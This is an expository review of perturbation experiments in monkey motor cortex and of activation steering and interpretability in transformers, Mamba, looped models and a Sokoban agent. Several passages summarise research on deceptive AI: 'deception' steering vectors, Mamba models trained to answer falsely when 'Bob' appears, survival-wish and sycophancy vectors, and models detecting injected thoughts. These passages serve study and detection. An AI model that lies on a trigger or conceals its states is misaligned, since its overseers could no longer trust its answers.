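Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether this region limits what an animal can learn. Two monkeys, J and L, moved a cursor to one of eight targets using activity from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. Each day the researchers used factor analysis to reduce this activity to ten shared signals, which a Kalman filter turned into cursor velocity. The best-fitting number of signals varied from 4 to 16 across days, but ten nearly always fitted almost as well.

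The decoder had two stages, and the researchers could scramble the input to either one. If they shuffled the ten signals before the Kalman filter, the monkey could still control the cursor with its existing patterns by using them for different directions. If they shuffled the electrodes before the factor analysis, the monkey needed patterns in which the electrodes varied together in new ways.

In a hypothetical example, a monkey controls a cursor with four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 always fire equally and move the cursor sideways, while neurons 3 and 4 always fire equally and move it up and down. Swapping the roles of the two pairs confuses the monkey at first, but every movement is still possible. If neurons 2 and 3 swap roles instead, neurons 1 and 3 move the cursor sideways and neurons 2 and 4 move it up and down. The total firing of these new pairs is always equal, so the cursor can only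 travel along a diagonal. To move it straight to the right, the monkey would have to fire neuron 1 without neuron 2, which it never does.

For the experiment, the researchers chose milder shuffles that would turn the cursor's movement by roughly 20 to 44 degrees, so that the monkeys could still use the new mapping to some extent. Monkey J then had 600 trials to learn it, and monkey L had 400.

Sadtler and colleagues found that the monkeys generally regained good control in 42 sessions with mappings inside the manifold but remained impaired in 54 sessions with mappings outside it. The difference was clear in both animals (*p* < 10⁻⁶ in J and *p* < 10⁻³ in L). When the original mapping returned, the monkeys briefly did worse after an inside-manifold session, presumably because they had to undo what they had learned, but not after an outside-manifold session.

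The difference doesn't seem to come from one type of mapping simply being harder. The two types impaired performance equally at first, lay at similar angles to the original mapping, and required similar changes in the neurons' preferred directions. For monkey L, the researchers also chose each type from the same number of possible shuffles, about 3.6 million.

Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) found that the monkeys learned within a session by linking a fixed repertoire of patterns to different movements, even though a better strategy was available. Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*, found a similar limit in human parietal cortex, where neurons adjusted to compensate for a changed decoder, but not when this required new patterns.

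The repertoire of activity patterns can grow with more time. In 2019, Oby and colleagues gave monkeys days of practice instead of hours. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, new patterns emerged, and the researchers established a causal link between them and the new skill. A BCI makes that link unusually easy to establish because the experimenters wrote the function that turns activity into movement.

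A manifold estimated in one task probably covers only part of the activity the circuit can produce. A pattern that never appears while a monkey moves a cursor might be ordinary when it climbs. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that most experiments are simple, which may bias activity towards few dimensions. Sadtler and colleagues make no claim about the motor cortex's true dimensionality for a similar reason.

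### Patterns in the wrong order

A perturbation can also produce a natural pattern at a time when it would not normally occur. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to test whether monkeys could produce a natural sequence of activity patterns in reverse. Carnegie Mellon University reports that they could not, even with visual feedback and the prospect of a reward.

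One simple explanation is recurrence. Suppose a circuit's connections turn its activity 10 degrees anticlockwise at each step. To turn it 10 degrees clockwise, an input would have to move it 20 degrees clockwise from where it was about to go, at every step. The monkeys may have had no way to supply such an input. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025) describes the finding as showing that these dynamics cannot change rapidly, which leaves open whether long practice could change them.

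These experiments concern patterns that an animal produces itself, but an electrode or a laser can force a circuit into states that the animal could not reach in a few hours of trying.

### What an unnatural push can reveal

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, imagine a Martian who studies a clock by moving its atoms. The Martian would learn very little about how the clock works by moving atoms one by one, and much more by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps its atoms in their usual places relative to one another. They argue that experimenters should likewise try to move a population of neurons to another state on its manifold.

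If such a push changes behaviour as the natural relation between activity and behaviour predicts, the neurons contain a signal that drives the behaviour. The experimenter can then look for a smaller group of neurons that has the same effect. If the behaviour doesn't change, either the neurons' activity only accompanied it, or other neurons have to change with them to affect it.

An experimenter learns much less from a perturbation off the manifold that has no effect. The area may be irrelevant, the perturbation may have reached too few neurons, or the right neurons may have fired in a pattern that later areas do not respond to. Jazayeri and Afraz cite Li and colleagues' mice, in which silencing only one hemisphere would have wrongly suggested that the area did not store the plan.

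When a perturbation off the manifold changes behaviour, the interpretation depends on how specific the change is. Electrical current in area MT biases monkeys' judgements towards one direction of motion, so it evidently conveys that direction despite any unnatural activity it causes. MT's columns help because neurons in a column naturally become more or less active together, and the current roughly imitates this pattern, although it also excites scattered distant cells.

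Less specific effects of a perturbation can mislead. If removing a transistor from a radio makes the sound noisier, that doesn't mean the transistor's job was to reduce noise. Jazayeri and Afraz also describe an experiment that stimulated single cone cells in people's eyes, which natural light practically never does. People saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen. If researchers had begun with this experiment, they might have missed the basic principle that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

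No perturbation is completely natural, because even one that gives an area a normal pattern of activity creates a mismatch between that area and the rest of the brain. The mismatch is needed to test what the area contributes. A normal pattern can also occur at an unnatural time, so Jazayeri and Afraz treat time as an extra axis, with a separate manifold for each moment. They cite Long and Fee (2008), who cooled the songbird area HVC. Cooling slowed the sequence of activity without changing the individual patterns, and the birds sang the same song more slowly.

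The argument is a good reason to be cautious about leaving the manifold by accident, but leaving it deliberately can be useful. O'Shea and colleagues learned from an extreme perturbation because the theories they were comparing predicted that it would fade in different ways.

### Hidden pathways in artificial networks

Researchers who edit an artificial network's activations often assume that the network could have reached the edited state on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues tested three common methods in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025): adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction (a summary in terms of a few active features), and copying part of one activation into another. All three produced activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation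 would explain.

Copying values from one natural state into another makes it hard to stay within the natural region. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough copying of this kind will produce a state outside any natural region except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

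An edit that pushes activity outside its natural patterns may do no harm. An output-null edit, for example, leaves the next stage's input unchanged. Some networks respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, so an unusual value with the right sign has the same effect as a typical one. But whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim it is meant to support. An edit that leaves the output unchanged may still alter the steps in between, which matters if the claim is about those steps.

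An edit causes more serious trouble when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural states. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which a network adds up the outputs of three units and returns "A" if the total is above zero and "B" otherwise. One of its two natural A states activates unit 1, and the other activates unit 2. Its two natural B states activate no units, and unit 3 is inactive in all four states.

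They then made a steering vector by subtracting the average B state from the average A state, and added it to each B state. Both answers changed to A. One of the steered states activated unit 1, as a natural A state does, but the other activated only unit 3. Someone who saw only the answers would think the vector had worked normally both times.

Hidden pathways can also cause problems that show up only later. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a context input to the network. The state that relied on unit 3 still gives A in many contexts, but it gives C when the context input is 0.9, while the natural states keep their usual answers. Nobody can test a large model in every context, so passing a set of tests doesn't rule out such problems.

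Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the edit to produce states near the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a moderate amount of this training brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. The training does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from natural activity from harmless ones.

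### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether a model computes from an edited value or the edit merely pushes it towards an answer. To create a case of real computation, they first trained 7-billion-parameter language models on puzzles in which each move changes a state, and had the models write down the state after every move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves.

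The researchers flipped this bit in a Qwen model's activations, at the token where the model had just recorded it, and left the text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the flipped state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not inserted a fixed answer.

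Shih and colleagues compared this with function vectors, a widely used kind of steering vector. To make one, a researcher averages the outputs of selected parts of a model over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added the vector to prompts whose examples they had mismatched, and measured how far it shifted the model back towards the right answer. They tested past tenses in a Qwen model and Spanish translation in a Llama model, on 64 new prompts each.

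As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correctly matched prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows how much of that effect each single-layer change produced.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled down to the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the matched prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

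At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The vector can't have worked by recreating the natural activation at that layer, because the natural activation had almost no effect there.

The models also differed in how much the vector's direction mattered. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or made things worse. In Qwen, three others, including one made for a different task, worked at least as well as the right one, though a random vector had a much weaker effect.

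The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The models may also normally spread information about the task over several tokens or layers, in which case copying any single activation would not be enough. The result therefore shows that a steering vector can work well and still be nothing like the change it seems to imitate, but not that steering vectors are usually this unnatural.

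### Steering along a curve

A steering vector moves activity in a straight line, but natural states may lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer, and the seven averages formed a ring with the days in order.

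If the ring were a perfect circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day of the week. Fitting a flat manifold, as factor analysis does, would not reveal this problem, because the plane that contains the ring also contains its empty middle.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages and compared moving from one day to another along the curve with moving in a straight line, taking 50 steps on each path. Along the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the days in order from Monday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any answer of the right kind.

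The distance between two activations correlated more strongly with the distance between the model's natural outputs when it was measured along the curve than in a straight line. The correlations were 0.999 and 0.36 for people's ages, and 0.99 and 0.89 for weekdays. When the researchers instead searched for activations that would make the outputs change naturally, the path they found followed the curve.

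A researcher using this method has to know which values to average and their order. This is easy for days, months, letters and ages, but honesty and caution have no obvious list of values. The two paths also start and end at the same points, so the curve matters most to researchers who want an intermediate state or want to know how the model moves between the endpoints.

### Control and explanation

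A researcher who only wants a model to answer in Spanish may not mind that a steering vector is 26 times the natural size. Neuroscientists sometimes don't need natural activity either. Jazayeri and Afraz note that phosphenes look unfamiliar to people, so the activity behind them is not natural, yet strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex still triggers eye movements. For control, it matters more whether the effect is reliable and what else the perturbation changes. Unnatural perturbations carry a greater risk of side effects, because they can activate pathways whose effects appear only in other contexts.

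An edit can change a model's answer without showing how the model computes it. Shih and colleagues also tried a function vector on their puzzles, and it produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for flipping the bit directly. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the researchers had identified as storing the bit, so the vector mostly made a different change. Only the direct edit showed where the model stores the bit and how it uses it.

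The same applies to research on dishonest AI. If adding a "deception" vector makes a model lie, the researcher has found only one sufficient cause of lying. Showing that the model also uses that direction when it lies without the added vector would require further evidence, such as that edits the size of natural changes have an effect, or that later steps respond to the edit as they do to the natural signal.

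### Can a system detect that something has pushed it?

An imposed state may be unusual enough for the system to detect. Azadi and colleagues (2023) trained monkeys to report whether light had just activated a small part of their inferotemporal cortex. The monkeys learned the task, but their success depended strongly on the image they were viewing, and they did worst when the screen was blank. The light probably distorted what they were already seeing rather than producing a separate sensation, which should have been easy to notice against a blank screen.

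The monkeys received rewards for correct reports, so they could learn to recognise the light's effects. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested language models that had not been specifically trained for such a task. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, injected a vector for a particular concept, and asked whether the model noticed a thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it almost never reported a thought when nothing was injected. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made its answers confused.

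Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread anyway. The model's report that a thought had been injected is stronger evidence, because it came before the model had written anything about the concept. The injections also did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions. Still, a mechanism that responds to any abnormal activity could explain the detections, and it would give the model no information about its ordinary states.

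Researchers have also injected concepts into recurrent states, which can carry them forward from step to step. In any of these systems, steering is harder to interpret if the animal or model notices the perturbation, because its behaviour may change in response to noticing it rather than to what the perturbation represents.

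## Reading and steering recurrent language models

Most tools for reading and steering language models were developed on transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several of these tools on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV, which both have a residual stream as well as a recurrent state.

Each steering vector was the average difference in activations between answers that showed a behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and answers that did not. Adding these vectors to the residual stream of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in a similar transformer. Some behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, hardly changed in either model.

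The same subtraction can be done on the recurrent state, and adding the resulting vector to the state also changed behaviour. Editing both the state and the residual stream had slightly more effect than editing either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the residual stream already changes the state, so a second edit adds less. In one example, they added a "use French" vector to the state of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model once, before it began its answer, and it wrote its story in French. The state may have preserved the edit's effect as the model wrote, but a model that has written one French sentence is likely to write another anyway.

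They also trained versions of Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on "Alice" prompts, where the model answered truthfully, could still often identify the right answer in "Bob" prompts. On hard questions, one common type of probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time, compared with 69% in the transformer. It did no better than chance on two of the eleven tasks, both arithmetic.

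Most of these results are consistent with the view that linear tools work because of the residual stream, since Mamba and RWKV have residual streams too and the probes read only those. The edits to the recurrent state are a better test of whether the tools work on recurrent activity. Researchers returned to such edits in 2026 with a new way of reading the state.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs none. It measures how an activation inside a model tends to affect the words that the model outputs, in four steps:

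1. Run a text through the model and pick an activation at some layer and token.
2. Calculate the derivative of the model's final activations, at that token and all later ones, with respect to the chosen activation. The result is a Jacobian, a table of slopes like the one that describes a single step of a recurrent network, except that it covers all the computation in between.
3. Do this for many texts and tokens, and average the tables.
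4. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average table. Then apply the model's own output vocabulary, which turns a final activation into a score for every word.

Suppose activations consist of two numbers and the average table has the rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.2). The table turns the activation (2, 1) into (1, 2.2). If the output vocabulary scores "Boston" by the first number of the result and "Seattle" by the second, "Seattle" scores higher, 2.2 to 1. The second row, (1, 0.2), is the direction in which a small push to the activation raises the score for "Seattle" fastest. The lens therefore supplies a possible steering vector for every word it scores.

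Two older methods also translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the output vocabulary directly, as if the activation were the final one. The tuned lens first applies a linear function fitted to reproduce the model's final prediction. Paulo and colleagues found that the tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that both methods mainly estimate the next word, while the Jacobian lens measures how strongly an activation promotes a word in the model's output.

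Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to argue that transformers have an internal "workspace". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares this idea to global workspace theory, in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. The lens can be useful whether or not the comparison holds.

The lens reads only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single token, and it works best in a middle range of layers. Averaging over texts also hides effects that vary with context. If an activation raises a word's score in half of the texts and lowers it equally in the others, the average slope is zero. Because the lens measures influence on the output, it misses anything the model is storing but not currently using.

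### Concepts in Mamba's state

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) extended the lens to recurrent states by taking the derivative with respect to the state instead of the residual stream. They fitted lenses to Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion) and two versions of Mamba-3 (1.5 billion), using 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

They tested the lenses on six kinds of task with known intermediate concepts. For example, a model may have to work out which city a landmark is in before answering a question about the surrounding state. The score depends on the highest rank the lens gives the right concept at any layer, among all the words in the vocabulary. A concept ranked first scores 1, tenth scores 0.5, and hundredth or lower scores 0. The table gives the average scores for Mamba-2.

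| Task | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state was more readable than the residual stream on every task, though neither revealed much about poetry. When Wang and Reid scrambled the order of the numbers in the state before reading it, the score for multihop questions fell from 0.557 to 0.021, so the state lens depends on where information is stored in the state. In every Mamba model they tested, reading the state and the residual stream together worked better than reading the residual stream alone on at least five of the six tasks.

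Mamba-2 correctly answers "Canada" when asked what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but both lenses detect the city by the end of the word "Needle". In one middle layer, the state lens then ranks "Seattle" first at every token to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token.

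Wang and Reid picked this example, and they also give one with the opposite result. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appears in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never reaches the top 100 in the state. In a broader test using lists of 80 words, the state lens still ranked about 7 of the earlier words in its top five at one layer or another towards the end of a list in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and about 6 in Mamba-3. The residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size, yielded about 2. These counts cover only what the lens can read. Pythia can also retrieve information from earlier tokens through attention, so it depends less on keeping them all in the current activation.

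Wang and Reid tested whether Mamba-2 needs the concepts in its state. They found up to ten lens directions that best described the state at each token and deleted them throughout the middle half of the network. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. As with area LIP in the monkeys, this does not rule out a contribution from the concepts in the state, because the residual stream may hold a second copy of them.

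### Naming a concept and reasoning with it

Wang and Reid also used the lens directions to replace one concept with another. Let *a* be the direction for the old concept and *b* the direction for the new one, both of length 1. Their edit changes the activation *x* to

*x* + |*x*·*a*|(*b* − *a*).

The term *x*·*a* measures how far the activation extends along the old concept's direction. The edit subtracts that amount of *a* and adds the same amount of *b*. Because the edit uses the absolute value of *x*·*a*, it always moves the activation from the old concept towards the new one.

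An earlier method swaps the amounts of the two concepts, which can strengthen the wrong one. If the two directions are at right angles, swapping 3 units of "Canada" with 1 of "Brazil" leaves more "Brazil" in the activation, but swapping −1 of "Canada" with 2 of "Brazil" leaves more "Canada".

In the simplest test, the prompt calls for a word such as the name of a country, and the edit is meant to make the model predict a different country. Wang and Reid edited both the state and the residual stream of Mamba-2 at every token, in the middle half of its layers. The new word reached the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for swapping. Editing only the state succeeded in 258 trials, and random edits of the same size to both the state and the residual stream succeeded in at most 4.

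Reasoning with the new concept was much harder. In the two-step test, the edit changes an intermediate concept, and the model has to give the answer that follows from the new one. If the question asks for a physicist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac". Mamba-2 gave the right answer in only 6 of 90 trials. In 37 trials, it gave the new concept itself, such as "Newton".

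Part of the problem is that these models are weak. Without any edit, Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly. But even on those 25, after the edit it gave the new answer 4 times and named the edited concept 10 times.

Mamba-3 had the strangest results. Editing the state alone produced the required answer in 16 of 90 trials, although in one of them the model gave that answer without an edit. Editing the state and the residual stream together never produced the required answer, and in 74 trials the model named the concept that the edit had inserted. For example, when the edit replaced an elephant with a snake and the required answer was "tongue", the state edit produced "tongue" and the combined edit produced "snake".

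Wang and Reid do not know why the combined edit fails. It may promote the new word so strongly that it crowds out the next step of reasoning, which would resemble the harm done by oversized steering vectors in transformers. Results from a version of the edit without the absolute value fit this explanation. When applied to the state alone, that version was less effective at making Mamba-3 name a new concept. But on the two-step questions it produced 12 required answers with the state alone and 14 with both places edited, so editing both does not always do harm.

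The researchers also tried Nemotron 3.5, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers. Applying the version of the edit without the absolute value to the residual stream produced 31 of the 90 required answers. The same edit to the recurrent state produced none, and combining the two edits worked no better than editing the residual stream alone. A larger model can therefore do more with an edited concept, but editing the recurrent state did not help in this case.

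In another experiment, they injected a concept into the state and asked the model what it was. Nemotron's top prediction was the injected word in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3's in 49 of 101, while Mamba-2 got it right 4 times and Mamba-1 never did. The test was easier than Lindsey's test of Claude, because the researchers had already written the start of the answer, including the claim to detect an injected thought, and the model only had to supply the word. The injections were also eight times the typical size of the activity, so they show that a very strong signal in the state can reach the output, but not that these models can report their ordinary states.

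### Amplifying activity that is already there

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve Mamba's performance rather than change which concepts it represented. They multiplied some of its activations by a constant, without adding a direction for any concept.

They began with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters and looked for a layer where much of the information seemed to pass through few parameters. They chose layer 20 of 24, where one statistic peaked, and set activations in its recurrent part to zero one at a time. Removing any one of 435 activations reduced accuracy by at least 2%, and they multiplied each of these by 5. They multiplied another 155, whose removal made little difference, by 2. They chose these settings using general text, without tuning them for particular tests.

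Across seven models and six benchmarks, Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27%, but some of their figures conflict. For the original Mamba, they give an average gain of 23.32% but a largest gain of 17.5%, on an instruction-following test. In a separate comparison on that test, the model scored 72.5% with and without the change. The improvement also seems smaller in larger models. On a long-text benchmark, the average score rose from 72.6% to 78.3% in the smallest Mamba and from 85.1% to 86.8% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. The method might improve small models with little compute, but it gives no control over the content of their output.

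### Edits that a looped transformer undoes

Looped transformers, unlike the affine networks in Chung and colleagues' theorem, could in principle correct errors and so restore content that someone has edited. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found one that does.

They studied Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs all 48 of its layers four times, and Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and ran its four-layer loop 16 times in their experiments. To fit the lens, they treated every pass through a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68, including the four outside its loop.

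A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops. This seems to be because Ouro was trained to predict the next word at the end of every loop. Each loop ends by converting its results into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back. An averaged table of slopes cannot track a concept through both conversions. Wang and Reid could read the content when they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they found words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second.

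They then edited concepts partway through the computation, for instance replacing France with Canada so that the answer to a question should change to Ottawa. When they edited loops 2, 3 and 4 together, Ouro gave the new answer in 38% of 192 trials, close to the 42% for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with ten times as many parameters. Editing a single loop worked less often, in 21% of trials for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4.

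Edits to different loops fail for different reasons. When an edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer typically rose to 7th place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th by the end of loop 4 as the old answer returned to first. Later loops had recomputed the original concept from the rest of the context. Loop 4 is the last, so no later loop can undo an edit there. Editing it alone often fails because the old answer is already well established by then, and a single edit is usually too weak to displace it.

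Ouro's ability to repair itself has limits. When Wang and Reid deleted the direction for one important concept in loop 2, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct, but only 6 did when they deleted the ten directions that best described the state. Like the mice with a movement plan in each hemisphere, Ouro seems to recover only if enough of the original information remains somewhere.

Edits to Huginn fail in another way. Its lenses can read an answer through all 16 passes, but each lens, and any edit along its directions, works only within about two passes of the point the lens is aimed at. Editing only the last group of passes had exactly the same effect as editing the last three groups, and editing only the second-to-last group gave the new answer in 3% of trials. The best edits worked in 13% of trials, though Huginn answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly.

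Huginn receives the original input again on every pass, and Wang and Reid showed that it depends on this to keep an answer. When they cut off the input halfway through, the answer's typical rank fell from 11th to 2,749th in one pass and soon reached chance. They also tried replacing the input partway through with that of a prompt differing by one word. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 variations, even when only the last few passes received the new input. So when an answer stays readable for 16 passes, Huginn is repeatedly working it out from the input, not storing it in the state for that long.

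The two models also differ in which edits they can report. When Huginn was about to name one concept and Wang and Reid swapped it for another, the new concept reached the top five predictions in 124 of 126 trials. But Huginn reported none of the 97 concepts injected without replacing another, whereas Ouro named the injected concept in 31% of trials. Wang and Reid link this difference to Ouro's training at the end of every loop. With only one model of each kind, they cannot separate the effect of that training from the models' other differences.

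### Loops that settle into a cycle

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* offers a likely reason why edits to Huginn fade. The study ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 maths problems and measured how quickly their states stopped changing. Huginn, Parcae (770 million parameters) and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, while Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) kept drifting.

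A state that settles this way has reached a fixed point, which the next pass leaves unchanged. Each layer inside the loop settles at its own fixed point, so the activity repeats the same cycle on every pass.

Receiving the input again on every pass helps the effect of a push to the state fade. Suppose the state is a single number, and each pass halves it and adds the input. If the input is 1, the state approaches 2 wherever it starts, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. A push therefore fades. Changing the input to 3 moves the state to 6, and Huginn behaved similarly when Wang and Reid replaced its input. If each pass instead kept the whole state and received no new input, the push would remain at full size.

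In trained models that had been converted from ordinary transformers, the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the update was between 0.45 and 0.52 in absolute value, close to the 0.5 in this example. Huginn's was 0.24, but Huginn also rescales its state repeatedly, so the linear analysis does not strictly apply. Because the update also has a nonlinear part, a model could have several cycles for the same input, and a large enough push might move it from one to another, as in a network with discrete attractors. The study did not edit any states, so it does not show how often this happens.

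To test why designers might want a loop to settle, the researchers trained models with 140 million parameters, using at most 16 passes, and fixed the fraction of the state that each pass carried forward. Predictions stayed about as good far beyond 16 passes when the fraction was 0.25, but got worse when it was 1. Designers who want a loop to run for longer therefore have a reason to make it shrink disturbances, including edits. A loop can also resist edits without settling, since Ouro rebuilt edited concepts within four loops even though its state keeps drifting.

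### Choosing what the next loop does

An edit to a looped model can also change which operation the next loop performs. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using small transformers that follow arrows between ten points. Given a starting point, the model has to find the point it reaches after following eight arrows. They trained some models to do this in eight loops and others in six, and rewarded only the final answer.

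Although every loop uses the same weights, a model's intermediate predictions advanced by about one arrow per loop on some inputs and about two on others. Wu and colleagues suspected that the state entering the loop caused this difference. They froze one of the six-loop models and trained a small linear layer to adjust its state before one extra loop.

The extra loop moved one arrow forward 48.2% of the time without the adjustment and 99.6% of the time with it. A second layer, trained to make the same loop move two arrows, succeeded 98.2% of the time. These tests used sets of arrows that neither the model nor the layers had seen in training. Because the layers adjusted each token separately, they could not follow the arrows themselves, so the frozen loop had to do it.

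The adjustment works largely through attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much information each token takes from the others. Wu and colleagues copied only the attention pattern from a run set to move two arrows into a run set to move one. The share of two-arrow answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, averaged across three models. They found a similar effect in Ouro-2.6B after light extra training on a task about people passing a letter to one another. Copying the attention patterns of 16 selected heads (separate units of attention) from a steered run gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for full steering and none without steering.

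A linear layer can do more than a steering vector because the change it makes depends on the state, but what it could achieve still depended on what the model had learned. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models that were identical except that one of each pair also received feedback after every loop, which taught it to move one arrow at a time. Linear layers made the models with this feedback move one arrow with 100% accuracy, but two arrows with only 13.2%. The models trained only on the final answer moved one arrow with 66.5% accuracy and two with 50.5%. The monkeys in Sadtler and colleagues' experiment had a similar limit when they learned new cursor mappings.

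Control also weakened with repetition. Applying the one-arrow layer before two successive loops gave the right answer 93.6% of the time. In a separate test, accuracy was 56.3% by the third loop. When the researchers mixed one-arrow and two-arrow steps, accuracy fell to 10.1% by the eighth loop. They had trained these layers for a single extra loop, so they trained others for repeated use, on eight-point versions of the task. Those layers were 97.4% accurate over loops 9 to 16, which their training had covered, and 35.1% accurate over loops 17 to 32.

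## Reading and changing plans in recurrent game-playing agents

A recurrent game-playing agent resembles a laboratory animal more than a recurrent language model does. The agent carries a state from one moment to the next, learns from reward, and acts in a world where researchers can check whether it does what its activity predicts. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, and text is its only observable behaviour. The most closely studied game-playing agent is the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

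In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent's network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square's numbers, a layer combines information from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. All three layers run three times before each move, each run being called a "tick", and these numbers carry over to the next move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent for 250 million moves. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing, and lost a little for every step. It was given no model of the game or method for looking ahead,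 yet it solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

The agent also helps test the suspicion that linear tools work only because of the transformer's residual stream, since the agent has no such stream running through its layers. But each layer's memory is partly additive, because at every tick it keeps a fraction of its old contents and adds something new.

### A plan laid out on the board

Earlier work had shown that the agent solves more puzzles if it has to wait before its first move, which suggested that it uses the time to plan. Bush and colleagues reasoned that a planning agent might store information about the future of each square. They looked for two concepts:

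- the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play thousands of games and labelled the squares afterwards. They then fitted linear probes to the 32 numbers a layer kept for each square. For comparison, they fitted other probes to the board itself, which shows only whether a square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent.

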